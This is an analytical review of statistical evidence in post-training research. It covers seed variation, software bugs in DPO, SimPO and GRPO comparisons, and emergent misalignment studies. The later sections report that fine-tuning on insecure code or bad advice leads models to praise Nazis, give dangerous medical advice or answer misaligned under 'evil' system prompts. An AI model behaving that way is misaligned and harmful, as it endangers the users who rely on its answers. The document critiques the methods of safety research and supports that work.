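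$$z_{\text{DPO}} = \beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right].$$

The reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy from before training, so $z$ measures how far training has moved the model towards the preferred answer. The loss pushes on each pair with strength $1/(1+e^z)$ and eases off as $z$ grows. SimPO uses the same loss but drops the reference model, divides each log-probability by the answer's length in tokens, and demands a margin $\gamma$:

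$$z_{\text{SimPO}} = \beta\left[\frac{\log \pi(y_w \mid x)}{|y_w|} - \frac{\log \pi(y_l \mid x)}{|y_l|}\right] - \gamma.$$

GRPO is an online reinforcement learning method. The model writes a group of answers to one prompt, a program scores them, and training makes answers that score above the group's average more likely and those below it less likely. If one of four answers is correct and scores 1 while the others score 0, the average is 0.25, so the correct answer is weighted +0.75 and each wrong one −0.25 (before rescaling).

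### Eight algorithms at four sizes

Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, compared these methods under unusually uniform conditions. Li's software, OXRL, gives every algorithm the same model loading, data handling, optimizer and scoring code, so that only the loss function changes. About 240 training runs covered eight algorithms and Qwen models with 0.5, 1.5, 3 and 7 billion weights. All runs used the school mathematics problems of GSM8K, but the answers used for training differed by method. SFT learned from reference solutions, the preference methods from pairs of the model's own answers, and the three versions of GRPO from answers the model generated during training.

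At 1.5 billion weights, the best version of GRPO led with 58.0% on the GSM8K test, ahead of SFT at 54.4%. SimPO came last of the five offline methods at 38.7%. (Another version of GRPO broke down and scored 5%.) At 7 billion weights, where Li trained only offline methods, SimPO came first:

| Method | 1.5 billion weights | 7 billion weights | 7 billion weights, looser scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 54.4 | 76.4 | 80.3 |
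| IPO (DPO with a squared loss) | 52.2 | 81.4 | 83.1 |
| KTO (single answers marked good or bad) | 51.2 | 80.2 | 82.5 |
| DPO | 49.1 | 83.9 | 85.0 |
| SimPO | 38.7 | 85.8 | 81.0 |

Nine of the ten pairs of methods change order between the first two columns, giving a Kendall's tau of −0.8. The last column, which uses a looser scoring rule, weakens this result considerably. Li's main scores count an answer only if it appears in the required format, while the looser rule also looks for a final answer elsewhere in the text and sometimes picks up the wrong number. Under the looser rule, DPO leads and SimPO drops to fourth. Li reports both sets of scores and attributes much of the reversal to formatting. SFT still falls from first to last under either rule.

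The training procedure also changed with model size. Li trained all the weights of the smaller models, but for the largest used LoRA, which freezes the pretrained weights and trains small added matrices. To check whether LoRA mattered, Li ran three methods with and without it at 3 billion weights and found little difference. But at that size the untrained model scored 63% under the looser rule and 11% under the strict one, so the check mostly compared how well the methods taught formatting.

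Li also used $\beta = 0.1$ for both DPO and SimPO, but $\beta$ means different things in the two formulas. Suppose both answers are 150 tokens long and the preferred one leads by 0.1 in log-probability per token, all of it gained in training. For DPO, $z = 0.1 \times 15 = 1.5$, and the push on this pair has fallen from 0.5 to 0.18. For SimPO, with Li's margin of 0.5, $z = 0.1 \times 0.1 - 0.5 = -0.49$, and the push is 0.62. Reaching $z = 0$ would take a lead of 5 per token, which means a probability about 150 times higher for every token. The push in SimPO therefore stayed almost at full strength on every pair, with no reference model to limit the change. This may be why SimPO fell below the untrained model at 3 billion weights, although it does not explain the good result at 7 billion.

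Li's other main finding concerns tasks that the models had not trained on. On GSM8K, the scores of five methods at 1.5 billion weights spanned 19.3 points. On MATH, a set of 5,000 competition problems, the same methods spanned only 0.54 points. One model's score on MATH has a standard error of about 0.6 points from the choice of questions alone, so the order of the five methods there means nothing, and SimPO's rise from last to second is no evidence of a reversal. The narrowing of the spread is convincing, however. On three tests of science questions and common sense, every trained model's average was within 0.3 points of the untrained model's. Training on school mathematics barely changed these other skills, so the methods had little room to differ.

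### Three seeds and one score

Li first ran the offline methods with several seeds and got the same score almost every time. The one exception was IPO at 0.5 billion weights, where one seed scored about half a point below the others. DPO at 1.5 billion weights scored exactly 51.18%, or 675 questions out of 1,319, with seeds 42, 123 and 456. The cause was a missing argument in the code:

1. Each run set its main random number generators from its own seed.
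2. The run then created a DistributedSampler, the component of PyTorch that shuffles the training data and divides it among processors. The sampler has a separate generator with a separate seed, and Li's code did not pass it the run's seed.
3. Without that argument, the sampler's seed is 0. PyTorch's *Source code for torch.utils.data.distributed* shuffles with this seed plus the number of the current pass through the data, so every run read the examples in the same order.
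4. Every run also started from the same pretrained weights and did its arithmetic in the same way, which left the seed nothing else to change.
5. All three runs therefore made identical updates and produced identical models. The test always took the model's most probable next token, so the models gave identical answers.

Li calls this a hidden determinism bug in PyTorch, but PyTorch documents the default. Giving the sampler its own generator is also a sound design, because it keeps data order the same when two methods use different amounts of randomness. The mistake was not setting that generator's seed from the run's seed. *Late-Layer Fusion is Enough* (2026), on models that handle images and text, discloses a similar mistake, in which its seeds changed the initial weights but not the order of the batches. The fix there is one line that resets all the generators just before training.

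Li passed the seed through and retrained all five offline methods at 1.5 billion weights:

| Method | Score before the fix | Mean of three seeds after the fix | Range after the fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 54.66 | 54.36 | 53.90 to 55.19 |
| IPO | 52.39 | 52.24 | 52.01 to 52.54 |
| KTO | 51.71 | 51.15 | 48.90 to 53.22 |
| DPO | 51.18 | 49.08 | 48.22 to 49.58 |
| SimPO | 43.44 | 38.67 | 36.85 to 41.09 |

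The ranking of the methods stayed the same, but the gaps between them changed. All five old scores are higher than the new means, perhaps because they shared one lucky data order. SFT's lead over DPO grew from 3.5 to 5.3 points, and the spread among the three methods with a reference model (DPO, IPO and KTO) grew from 1.2 to 3.2 points. Li's summary still puts the effect of the loss function at about 1 point, which matches the scores from before the fix. The reported standard deviations for these five methods are also a little low, because Li divides by the number of runs instead of one less than that. For DPO, the usual formula gives 0.75 instead of 0.61.

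Li did not repeat the runs at 7 billion weights, and the results there still show a spread of 0.0 for SFT, DPO and SimPO. This is stranger than before because LoRA's added matrices start from random numbers. In the Greek study of Kirouane and Petrocheilos, those numbers came from the seed, so two seeds should give different models even with the same data order. Apparently the seed did not affect those matrices either, so each score at 7 billion weights amounts to one run.

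At 3 billion weights, DPO scored 16.45% with one seed and 12.43% with another. With seed 42, DPO and SimPO also scored exactly what they had before the fix, so that table may still include some old runs. If single runs at 7 billion weights have a standard deviation of 2 points, the gap between two methods has a standard error of 2.8 points. SimPO's 9.4-point lead over SFT would then very probably survive new seeds, but its 2-point lead over DPO might not. Running all five methods three times would settle this and take about 90 GPU-hours, or roughly $270 at the price Li quotes.

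### Can five runs show that no variant beats DPO?

Li also trained 20 preference methods, including DPO, with five seeds each on models with 1.5 billion weights. None of the other 19 was significantly better than DPO after a Bonferroni correction, which lowered the significance threshold to 0.0026 per comparison. SimPO was significantly worse. Li concludes that practitioners can safely use plain DPO and that researchers should put less effort into new loss functions.

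According to Li, five seeds give 80% power to detect an effect of 0.8 standard deviations, which Li equates with 1 point. The power is actually about 20% at the ordinary 5% level and about 2% at the corrected level. By the usual sample-size formula, 80% power at the 5% level takes 25 runs per method. DPO's scores had a standard deviation of 2.27 points in this experiment, so 0.8 standard deviations is about 1.8 points, not 1. If a rival's scores varied as much, five runs of each method would have 80% power to detect the rival's advantage only if that advantage were about 8 points.

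ORPO, the best of the alternatives to DPO, averaged 53.9% against DPO's 49.8%. The 95% interval for its lead, before any correction for multiple comparisons, runs from about 1 to 7 points. This interval cannot support the claim that the choice of method hardly matters, which would need an equivalence test. There is also some reason to believe ORPO's lead is real, because ORPO adds an SFT term to its preference loss, and SFT beat DPO by 5 points in Li's main comparison at the same size.

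Li gave each method its published default settings and argues that tuning would probably not have changed the outcome, since no rival won. But the lack of a winner is weak evidence for this when the test would miss most real improvements. Using defaults is one defensible form of equal tuning, but it limits the claim to methods at their defaults. Li also lists the same learning rate for every method.

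Li also notes that 12 of the 20 methods ended with byte-identical losses on all five seeds, and again blames the sampler. Identical training should produce identical models and therefore identical scores, yet every one of the 20 methods has a standard deviation of at least 0.60 points across its five scores. The losses and the scores may come from different batches of runs, or the scoring may have added noise. If the scoring added noise, the five "seeds" for each of those 12 methods would be one trained model scored five times, and their spread would not measure how much results vary with retraining. Every $p$-value in the comparison depends on these spreads.

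### Gains that vanish when someone scores the models again

Reasoning models usually answer by sampling, drawing each token at random according to its probability, so the same trained model's score varies each time it takes a test. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) gave nine models the same tests 20 times. On AIME'24, a mathematics competition with 30 questions, the same model's scores could differ by up to 15 percentage points. Running the same test on different computing clusters changed a model's score by up to 8 points. Many papers had claimed progress based on gains of one or two questions, each worth 3.3 points.

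They then scored a collection of published models under one setup, with ten repetitions on the small competitions. Several of these models came from the same starting point, a 1.5-billion-weight model called R1-Distill, which other teams had trained further with reinforcement learning:

| Model | AIME'24 (mean ± standard deviation) | AIME'25 |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill, the starting point | 28.7 ± 4.8 | 22.3 ± 5.2 |
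| Open-RS2 | 31.3 ± 7.7 | 22.7 ± 5.6 |
| STILL-3 | 34.7 ± 5.5 | 24.0 ± 6.4 |
| FastCuRL | 36.3 ± 4.3 | 27.0 ± 3.7 |
| DeepScaleR | 37.0 ± 6.6 | 30.3 ± 4.3 |

With ten repetitions, the gap between two of these averages has a standard error of 2 to 3 points. The Open-RS team reported gains of 10 to 15% on several tests, but its models scored within noise of the model they started from. Only DeepScaleR showed clear gains across the tests. FastCuRL improved mainly on the older competition, which Hochlehnert and colleagues took as a sign of overfitting to it, and STILL-3 showed no significant improvement.

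Reinforcement learning did help models that had received no post-training. One such method raised a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's score on 500 competition problems from 64.6% to 77.9%, about the same as the version post-trained by Qwen's developers. SFT on reasoning written by larger models gave the steadiest gains. These results come from small models and methods of early 2025.

The repetitions in this study resample answers from finished models, so they cannot show whether DeepScaleR's training method would produce a better model again. *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026) reports three GRPO runs on one 7-billion-weight model. The runs averaged 50.2, 50.2 and 49.5 over six tests, but their scores on AIME'24 ranged from 24.2 to 26.5. Averaging over many questions can make retraining look stable even when scores on a small test vary by about one question.

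*When Correct Solutions Repeat* (2026) shows what a single training seed could have suggested. It compares GRPO with a version that gives more credit to rare correct solutions:

| Seed | Lead when the model gets one attempt per problem | Lead when it gets 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | −0.1 | +3.4 |
| 42 (the main experiment) | +1.0 | +4.4 |
| 123 | −0.5 | +2.3 |

The main experiment used seed 42, which gave the new method its largest lead on both measures. The new method led on every seed with 256 attempts, but only on seed 42 with one attempt.

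Repeated scoring cannot correct a badly measured baseline. In 2025, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven widely discussed papers on reinforcement learning for language models, some of which reported large gains from random rewards or from a single training example. In most of them, the starting model's score was well below the scores from its developers or from standardized tests. In quite a few cases, the trained model scored lower than the starting model did when tested properly. Likely causes of the low baseline scores include wrongly formatted prompts, programs that failed to find the answer in the model's text, and poor sampling settings.

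Li's 3-billion-weight model went from 11% to 63% when the scoring became less strict about format, so a method that taught it only the format could have appeared to improve its mathematics by 52 points. Chandak and colleagues compared some scores obtained without worked examples in the prompt with official scores obtained with them. They concede that this is not fully fair, but argue that training said to add reasoning ability should at least beat adding a few examples to the prompt.

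Scoring artefacts do not explain all of the surprising results. In *Mirage or Method?*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested several of these results on different models and tasks. Many appeared only on tasks the model could already solve in some of its attempts. On harder tasks, the unusual techniques taught the model little, while standard reinforcement learning still worked.

### A baseline weakened by its own software

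Running two methods through different software adds another difference between them. Several teams reported that their "mixed-policy" methods, which blend SFT and reinforcement learning in one stage, beat SFT alone or SFT followed by reinforcement learning. Limozin, Durech and colleagues (2026), in *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning*, traced much of the advantage to two bugs in the software that trained the baselines.

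The larger bug was in DeepSpeed, a widely used training library. When a batch does not fit in a GPU's memory, the program splits it into micro-batches, adds up their gradients and updates the weights once. To save more memory, some teams kept the optimizer on the CPU, so the library had to copy the gradients there. From September 2024, it copied them only after the first micro-batch. With a batch split into four, the optimizer would have ignored three quarters of the examples at every step, without any error message.

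The second bug was in how the software averaged losses across mini-batches. If one mini-batch has 100 answer tokens with an average loss of 1 and another has 900 with an average loss of 2, the correct average per token is 1.9. The software instead averaged the two averages, which gives 1.5 and puts too much weight on tokens in short answers.

Limozin and colleagues fixed the bugs one at a time and trained a 7-billion-weight Qwen model with SFT three times in each condition:

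| Software for SFT | Average over six tests (± standard deviation) |
|---|---|
| Both bugs present | 48.3 ± 0.8 |
| Averaging fixed | 49.1 ± 0.9 |
| Optimizer fixed | 53.4 ± 0.4 |
| Both fixed | 54.0 ± 0.2 |
| An independent program, verl | 53.8 ± 0.1 |

The three runs with both bugs agreed closely, so more seeds would not have exposed the problem, but a second program written by other people did. The mixed-policy methods ran on verl, which does not use DeepSpeed, so the larger bug held back only the baselines.

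A third weakness was in ordinary hyperparameter tuning. The team behind SRFT, one of the mixed-policy methods, had trained its SFT baseline with a learning rate a tenth of what the other teams used. With the other teams' settings, the baseline gained 5.5 points, and SRFT's lead over it shrank from 7.6 points to 2.1.

With correct software, SFT followed by reinforcement learning averaged 57.0 on the mathematics tests, against 53.2 for SRFT, the best of the five mixed-policy methods. SRFT was still ahead on tests of science and general knowledge, 62.5 to 59.9. Limozin and colleagues ran their own pipeline with three seeds, but they reran only two of the competing methods, once each, and took the other scores from the original papers. One rerun scored 3.8 points below its published result in mathematics, a gap as large as the lead over SRFT. The evidence that the old baselines were flawed is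 therefore stronger than the evidence for the new ranking. Limozin and colleagues also did not try mixed-policy training on top of a correctly trained SFT model, which they accept might help.

### Three seeds at the smallest size

Pretraining comparisons often repeat runs only at the smallest scale, where they take the least compute. *Normalize-Then-Precondition* (2026) compares a new optimizer with three others on models of up to 1.7 billion weights. It reports the average and standard deviation over three matched seeds for the smallest model, GPT-2 Small, but only single runs for the larger ones. *ReScraper* (2026), on cleaning web text for pretraining, uses five seeds at its smallest size and calls this common practice. Its cleaned text beat a rival's by 0.0140 in the main table's single runs and by 0.0123 on average over five seeds, so the single runs slightly overstated its advantage.

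Training a small model with three seeds gives an estimate of the seed variation at that size. Whether that estimate supports claims about larger models depends on how big the gaps between designs are. Monea, Godey and colleagues (2026) give enough detail to check this in *The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis*. They changed the standard language-model design so that the network stores information for later words in one stream of computation and predicts the next word in another. They trained each design once at each of five sizes, from 53 million to 1.7 billion weights, with the same data order for every design. At the second-smallest size, they also trained each design with three seeds, on half as much text.

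The new design's loss was lower than the standard design's by 0.042 at the smallest size and 0.068 at the largest. It was also about 0.02 lower at every size than the loss of a control that uses the same extra computation without separating the two jobs. In the three-seed check, the gap to the control was 0.0153 with a $t$ statistic of 6.8, which implies a standard deviation of only about 0.003 between runs. That estimate rests on three runs of each design, so the true standard deviation could be as high as 0.008.

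Suppose the standard deviation between runs is 0.008 at every model size. Two single runs of equally good designs would then typically differ by about 0.011. The gap of 0.068 over the standard design is six times that, so even much more noise in the large models would not erase it. The gap of 0.02 over the control is less than twice the typical difference, so a result at one size is not enough to establish it. Finding the same result at all five sizes is stronger evidence, although the five are not fully independent because they all used one data order. Monea and colleagues also expect the advantage over the standard design to keep growing with size, but it rose only from 0.067 to 0.068 between the two largest models, far too little to show a trend.

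Conclusions that two methods perform equally transfer less well between sizes. At the size with three seeds, Monea and colleagues showed that two of their control designs were equivalent to within 0.01. At the smallest size, where they ran each design once, the two were 0.013 apart.

The seed check also covered only the loss. The new design answered 2 to 3% more benchmark questions correctly at every size, but those figures come from single runs. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) trained models with 1.3 billion weights on 100 billion tokens with eight seeds and found that accuracy on several benchmarks varied greatly between seeds, even when every run read the same data in the same order.

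A team that has compute for only a few extra runs can use them at the model size that matters most to its conclusions. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) tests whether a short phase of training on artificial data improves later pretraining. Most of its results come from single runs, but it trained both approaches with three paired seeds for the 3-billion-weight setting that mattered most to its argument. In every test category, the difference between the approaches had the same direction on all three seeds. A measure of how well the model repeats earlier text word for word improved on two seeds and got worse on the third, so the paper relies on results from other settings for that part of its argument.

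## Do findings about misaligned models repeat across seeds?

Safety researchers also compare training methods, often by how frequently the finished model misbehaves. Much of this work concerns emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on a narrow task makes it behave badly on unrelated questions. Betley and colleagues reported the effect in 2025 after fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming exchanges in which the assistant wrote insecure code without warning the user. The resulting model sometimes praised Nazis or gave dangerous medical advice, while a copy fine-tuned on secure code did not.

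Such models let researchers test remedies on a small scale. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) tried three: mixing harmless examples into the bad data, fine-tuning on harmless examples afterwards, and adding an instruction to the training prompts that makes the bad behaviour acceptable. Researchers often reuse the insecure-code dataset for such tests, so that a change in behaviour cannot come from a different set of bad examples. Reusing it does not show whether the misalignment itself returns with a new seed or whether it depends on this dataset.

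### Twelve models and two seeds

Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, scored over a million model responses to find out how reliably the effect appears. They first reproduced it in GPT-4o. After training on insecure code, the model gave misaligned answers to the eight original questions 7.5% of the time, compared with 20% in the original study. After training on secure code, the rate was 0.2%.

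They then turned to 12 open-weight models with 4 to 671 billion weights. They fine-tuned each model on insecure code and, separately, on secure code, and did this with two seeds. Each fine-tuned model completed 240 unfinished sentences three times, and another language model scored the completions from 0 to 10, where 10 is fully aligned. Schreiber and Goldstein measured the effect as the gap between the average scores of the secure-code and insecure-code versions, which removes harm that any fine-tuning on code would do. They called the effect consistent if the gap was statistically significant with both seeds. Only the first two models in this table passed:

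| Model | Weights (billions) | Gap with seed 100 | Gap with seed 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671 | +3.06 (p < 0.001) | +4.42 (p < 0.001) |
| Qwen3-235B | 235 | +1.02 (p < 0.001) | +1.21 (p < 0.001) |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 671 | +1.34 (p = 0.205) | +2.29 (p = 0.010) |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 70 | +0.99 (p = 0.051) | +2.06 (p < 0.001) |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 30 | +0.34 (p = 0.192) | +1.00 (p < 0.001) |
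| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 70 | +0.33 (p = 0.057) | −0.37 (p = 0.038) |

The other six models showed no significant gap, but one of them has a result for only one seed, so it could not have counted as consistent.

More than two of the 12 models are probably susceptible. Requiring significance in two tests squares the power, so a real effect that each test detects 80% of the time passes both only 64% of the time. Llama-3.1-70B missed the cutoff by 0.001, yet its average gap is larger than that of Qwen3-235B, which passed.

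The tests also differed in precision. For DeepSeek-V3.1-Base with seed 100, the two versions' scores differed by 1.34 on a scale from 0 to 10, with a p-value of 0.205. With 720 scores per version, that gap would be at least five standard errors, and the p-value would be far smaller. Schreiber and Goldstein left out completions marked as code, and at least one version must have had fewer than about 50 scores left to produce that p-value.

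A significant result with one seed can mislead, because each test compares only two finished models. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct came out slightly worse after training on insecure code with one seed and significantly better with the other. Sampling more completions would measure each gap more precisely, but it wouldn't show whether the model would come out better or worse with a third seed.

Larger models tended to be more susceptible. Across 13 models, including GPT-4o at an estimated 200 billion weights, the correlation between size and average gap was 0.67. Schreiber and Goldstein caution that this correlation could be due to the few models with the largest gaps, or to differences between model families rather than size.

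Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, found no clear relationship between model size and misalignment in eight models fine-tuned on 13 datasets. On a scale from 0 (no change) to 1 (the worst possible behaviour), a Ministral model with 14 billion weights scored 0.565, a Llama model with 70 billion scored 0.306 and a Gemma model with 31 billion scored 0.079. The two studies are compatible if size matters only above about 200 billion weights, since the largest model Domingues and colleagues tested has 70 billion.

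Domingues and colleagues trained each combination of model and dataset once. Their confidence intervals come from resampling the test questions, so, as they acknowledge, the intervals leave out variation between training seeds. Averaging over 13 datasets probably evens out some of that variation, but small differences in their ranking, such as 0.236 against 0.220, may not hold after retraining.

### Stopping before the misalignment appears

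Schreiber and Goldstein also saved copies of each model during its roughly 40 training steps. For each of the seven combinations of model and seed that showed the effect, they found the latest copy with no significant gap from the secure-code version. These copies had learned an average of 93% of the insecure-code task, and five of the seven had learned at least 90%. They conclude that the misalignment comes from continuing to train after the model has mostly learned the task, and that stopping early avoids it.

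The safe stopping point depended on the seed. Qwen3-235B was safe until step 24 with one seed, when it had learned 97% of the task, but only until step 12 with the other, when it had learned 75%. A developer who applied the first run's stopping point to the second would have stopped 12 steps too late, so each run needs its own monitoring. The criterion for safety is also lenient, because it is not an equivalence test and because choosing the latest copy that passes favours copies in which noise hid a gap.

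Early stopping worked much less well on a second dataset. After fine-tuning on reckless medical advice, all 12 models were significantly misaligned, and none stayed aligned through 90% of the training progress, measured by the loss. Some test sentences concern human safety, which is close to what the medical data teaches. Still, the finding that the effect is rare applies to insecure code, not to harmful fine-tuning in general.

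### Rates of a few percent

Many studies report the share of answers that a judge model classes as misaligned, and comparisons become unreliable when that share is small. Betley and colleagues found that presenting insecure code as teaching material largely removed the misalignment caused by fine-tuning on it. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on both versions. The insecure-code fine-tunes gave misaligned answers 1.8 to 5.2% of the time and the educational ones 4.5 to 8.0%, which if anything reverses the expected order.

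Each of these rates comes from 400 answers. If the answers were independent, the binomial formula would give a 95% interval of about 0.9 to 3.6% for the lowest rate and 3.5 to 7.9% for 5.2%. But the 400 answers are 50 attempts at each of eight questions, and a model tends to answer the same question in similar ways. In another of Nadaf's experiments, a model trained on bad code gave 12 misaligned answers out of 670, or 1.8%. The interval is 1.0 to 3.1% if the answers are treated as independent, but Nadaf counts the 52 different questions as the sample and gets 0.3 to 9.9%. A control trained on harmless data gave 1.0% misaligned answers, well inside Nadaf's interval.

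By the usual sample-size formula, distinguishing a 2% rate from a 4% rate with 90% power takes about 1,500 independent answers from each model. This figure doesn't account for differences between training runs.

The measured rate of misalignment also depends on the questions. Betley and colleagues found a rate of 20% on eight questions picked for their interesting answers, but 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) measured rates of 27 to 35% for three misaligned models on 168 questions, and 39 to 51% on another nine.

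Nadaf's main measure compares the probabilities that a model assigns to a prewritten misaligned answer and a prewritten aligned one. Every question therefore contributes a number instead of a yes or no, which avoids having to count rare answers. By this measure, the first training step on insecure code pushed the model further towards misaligned answers than the first step on the educational version did in 69% of 75 groups of questions. The measure is more sensitive than counting, but a shift in probabilities may not change what the model writes, and the answers of Nadaf's finished models did not show this difference.

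### A reward whose effect changed sign

*Why2Speak* (Mendi and Bent, 2026) studied whether a model's written reasoning is faithful, meaning that it influences the decision that follows. The model, Qwen3-8B, reads a group conversation, reasons in writing and then decides whether to speak or stay silent. Replacing the reasoning with filler text of the same length changed 40.3% of the decisions, while cutting it off halfway changed 27.7%. The difference of 12.6 points is an estimate of how much the content of the reasoning matters.

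They then trained the model by GRPO with two different rewards. One rewarded only correct decisions. The other added a bonus when cutting the reasoning short would have changed the decision, which was meant to make the model rely on its reasoning more. Each reward had three seeds:

| Reward | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions only | +4.6 | −7.0 | +11.0 | +2.9 |
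| Correct decisions plus bonus | +8.0 | +11.0 | +6.3 | +8.4 |

The bonus would have looked slightly helpful with only the first seed, very helpful with only the second, and harmful with only the third. Mendi and Bent tested the results across conversations and found all six statistically significant, including the two with opposite signs for the same reward. Those tests apply to six finished models, but each reward has only three results, one from each training run.

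Compared run by run, the averages differ by 5.6 points, with a standard error of about 5.5. Mendi and Bent conclude that the bonus did not measurably improve results and that researchers should treat the training run as the unit of evidence. Three seeds are too few to rule out a useful benefit, but neither reward raised the average above the untrained model's 12.6 points.

### Where the effect is stable

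Emergent misalignment seems to occur much more reliably when the training data is bad advice instead of bad code. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that fine-tuning GPT-4o on incorrect answers in any of eight fields, including health, law, car maintenance and mathematics, misaligned it to a similar degree, and more than insecure code did. Bad medical, financial and sports advice each misaligned Haseeb and Tahir's models, which had only 3 billion weights.

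Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, offer a reason for the difference. They measured how close each test question was to the training data in the model's internal representation before fine-tuning. After fine-tuning, closer questions got worse answers in all 12 combinations of model and dataset, with an average rank correlation of −0.73. They averaged the questions in groups of up to 20 and reported the best-fitting layer of the network, both of which make the correlation look stronger. The same content produced only about half as much misalignment when they wrote it as code instead of advice. A null result on insecure code may therefore reflect that dataset's distance from the test questions more than it reflects the model.

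Results from training runs with different settings also point to a stable effect. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that misalignment mostly rose as training loss fell, across datasets and model families. They tried several learning-rate schedules on one model and dataset, but found no run that learned the task equally well and stayed meaningfully better aligned. The apparent differences between runs shrank as they collected more test answers.

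Other findings about misaligned models depend on details of the fixed dataset. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, fine-tuned a model alternately on bad and good financial advice. About 40 good examples seemed to cure the model, and a second round of bad advice had little effect. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, the rapid cure largely disappeared and a second round of bad advice misaligned the model again. Running more seeds could not have exposed the mismatch, because every run shared it.

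### "Does this happen on average?" and "can this happen?"

A claim that one remedy reduces misalignment more than another is about averages, so testing it requires several independent training runs per remedy and an interval for the difference between them. It also requires more than one dataset if the claim extends beyond insecure code. Dubiński and colleagues mostly used three seeds, but when misalignment on some questions surprisingly fell as they added more insecure code to the mix, they checked by training six models at each of three key mixtures. The intervals at the peak and the trough did not overlap.

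A behaviour that appears in only some runs still matters for safety, because a developer releases one trained model and its users experience that model's behaviour, not the average over seeds. If one fine-tune in five is misaligned, a company that makes dozens will almost certainly produce a misaligned one.

One run is enough to show that training can produce a misaligned model, provided that the result is real. To check this, researchers have to score the same model again on newly sampled answers, rule out a general loss of ability, and compare it with a control trained on the same prompts with harmless answers. Searching many seeds for the worst model is also acceptable, as long as the new answers confirm the result.

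Showing that something does not happen takes far more runs. If a fraction $q$ of seeds leads to a misaligned model, then $k$ runs all come out clean with probability $(1-q)^k$. With $q = 0.2$, two clean runs occur 64% of the time. The largest $q$ that remains compatible with $k$ clean runs, at 95% confidence, is $1 - 0.05^{1/k}$:

| Clean runs | Share of seeds that could still lead to misalignment |
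|---|---|
| 2 | up to 78% |
| 3 | up to 63% |
| 10 | up to 26% |
| 59 | up to 5% |

Even these figures are reliable only if the test detects misaligned models, and a standard set of questions may miss them. Dubiński and colleagues mixed insecure code with harmless conversations and averaged over three seeds. With up to 90% insecure code in the mix, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to the standard questions less than 0.4% of the time. When they told the same models to answer in a code template like the one in the training data, the rate was 25% with 90% insecure code and 22% with only 20%. Standard questions may also miss misalignment in models whose training was stopped early. When Schreiber and Goldstein gave their early-stopped Qwen3-235B system prompts such as one telling it to be evil, 43 to 48% of its answers were misaligned, compared with 52 to 53% for the fully trained model and 21 to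 27% for the secure-code version.

Research on misaligned models needs both verified single cases and comparisons across many training runs. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that many studies of misaligned behaviour need stronger evidence before they can support decisions about releasing or regulating models, and they propose graded levels of evidence. A single verified case can justify testing every new model for the behaviour, but a regulator who wants to require one remedy over another needs to compare them across many training runs.
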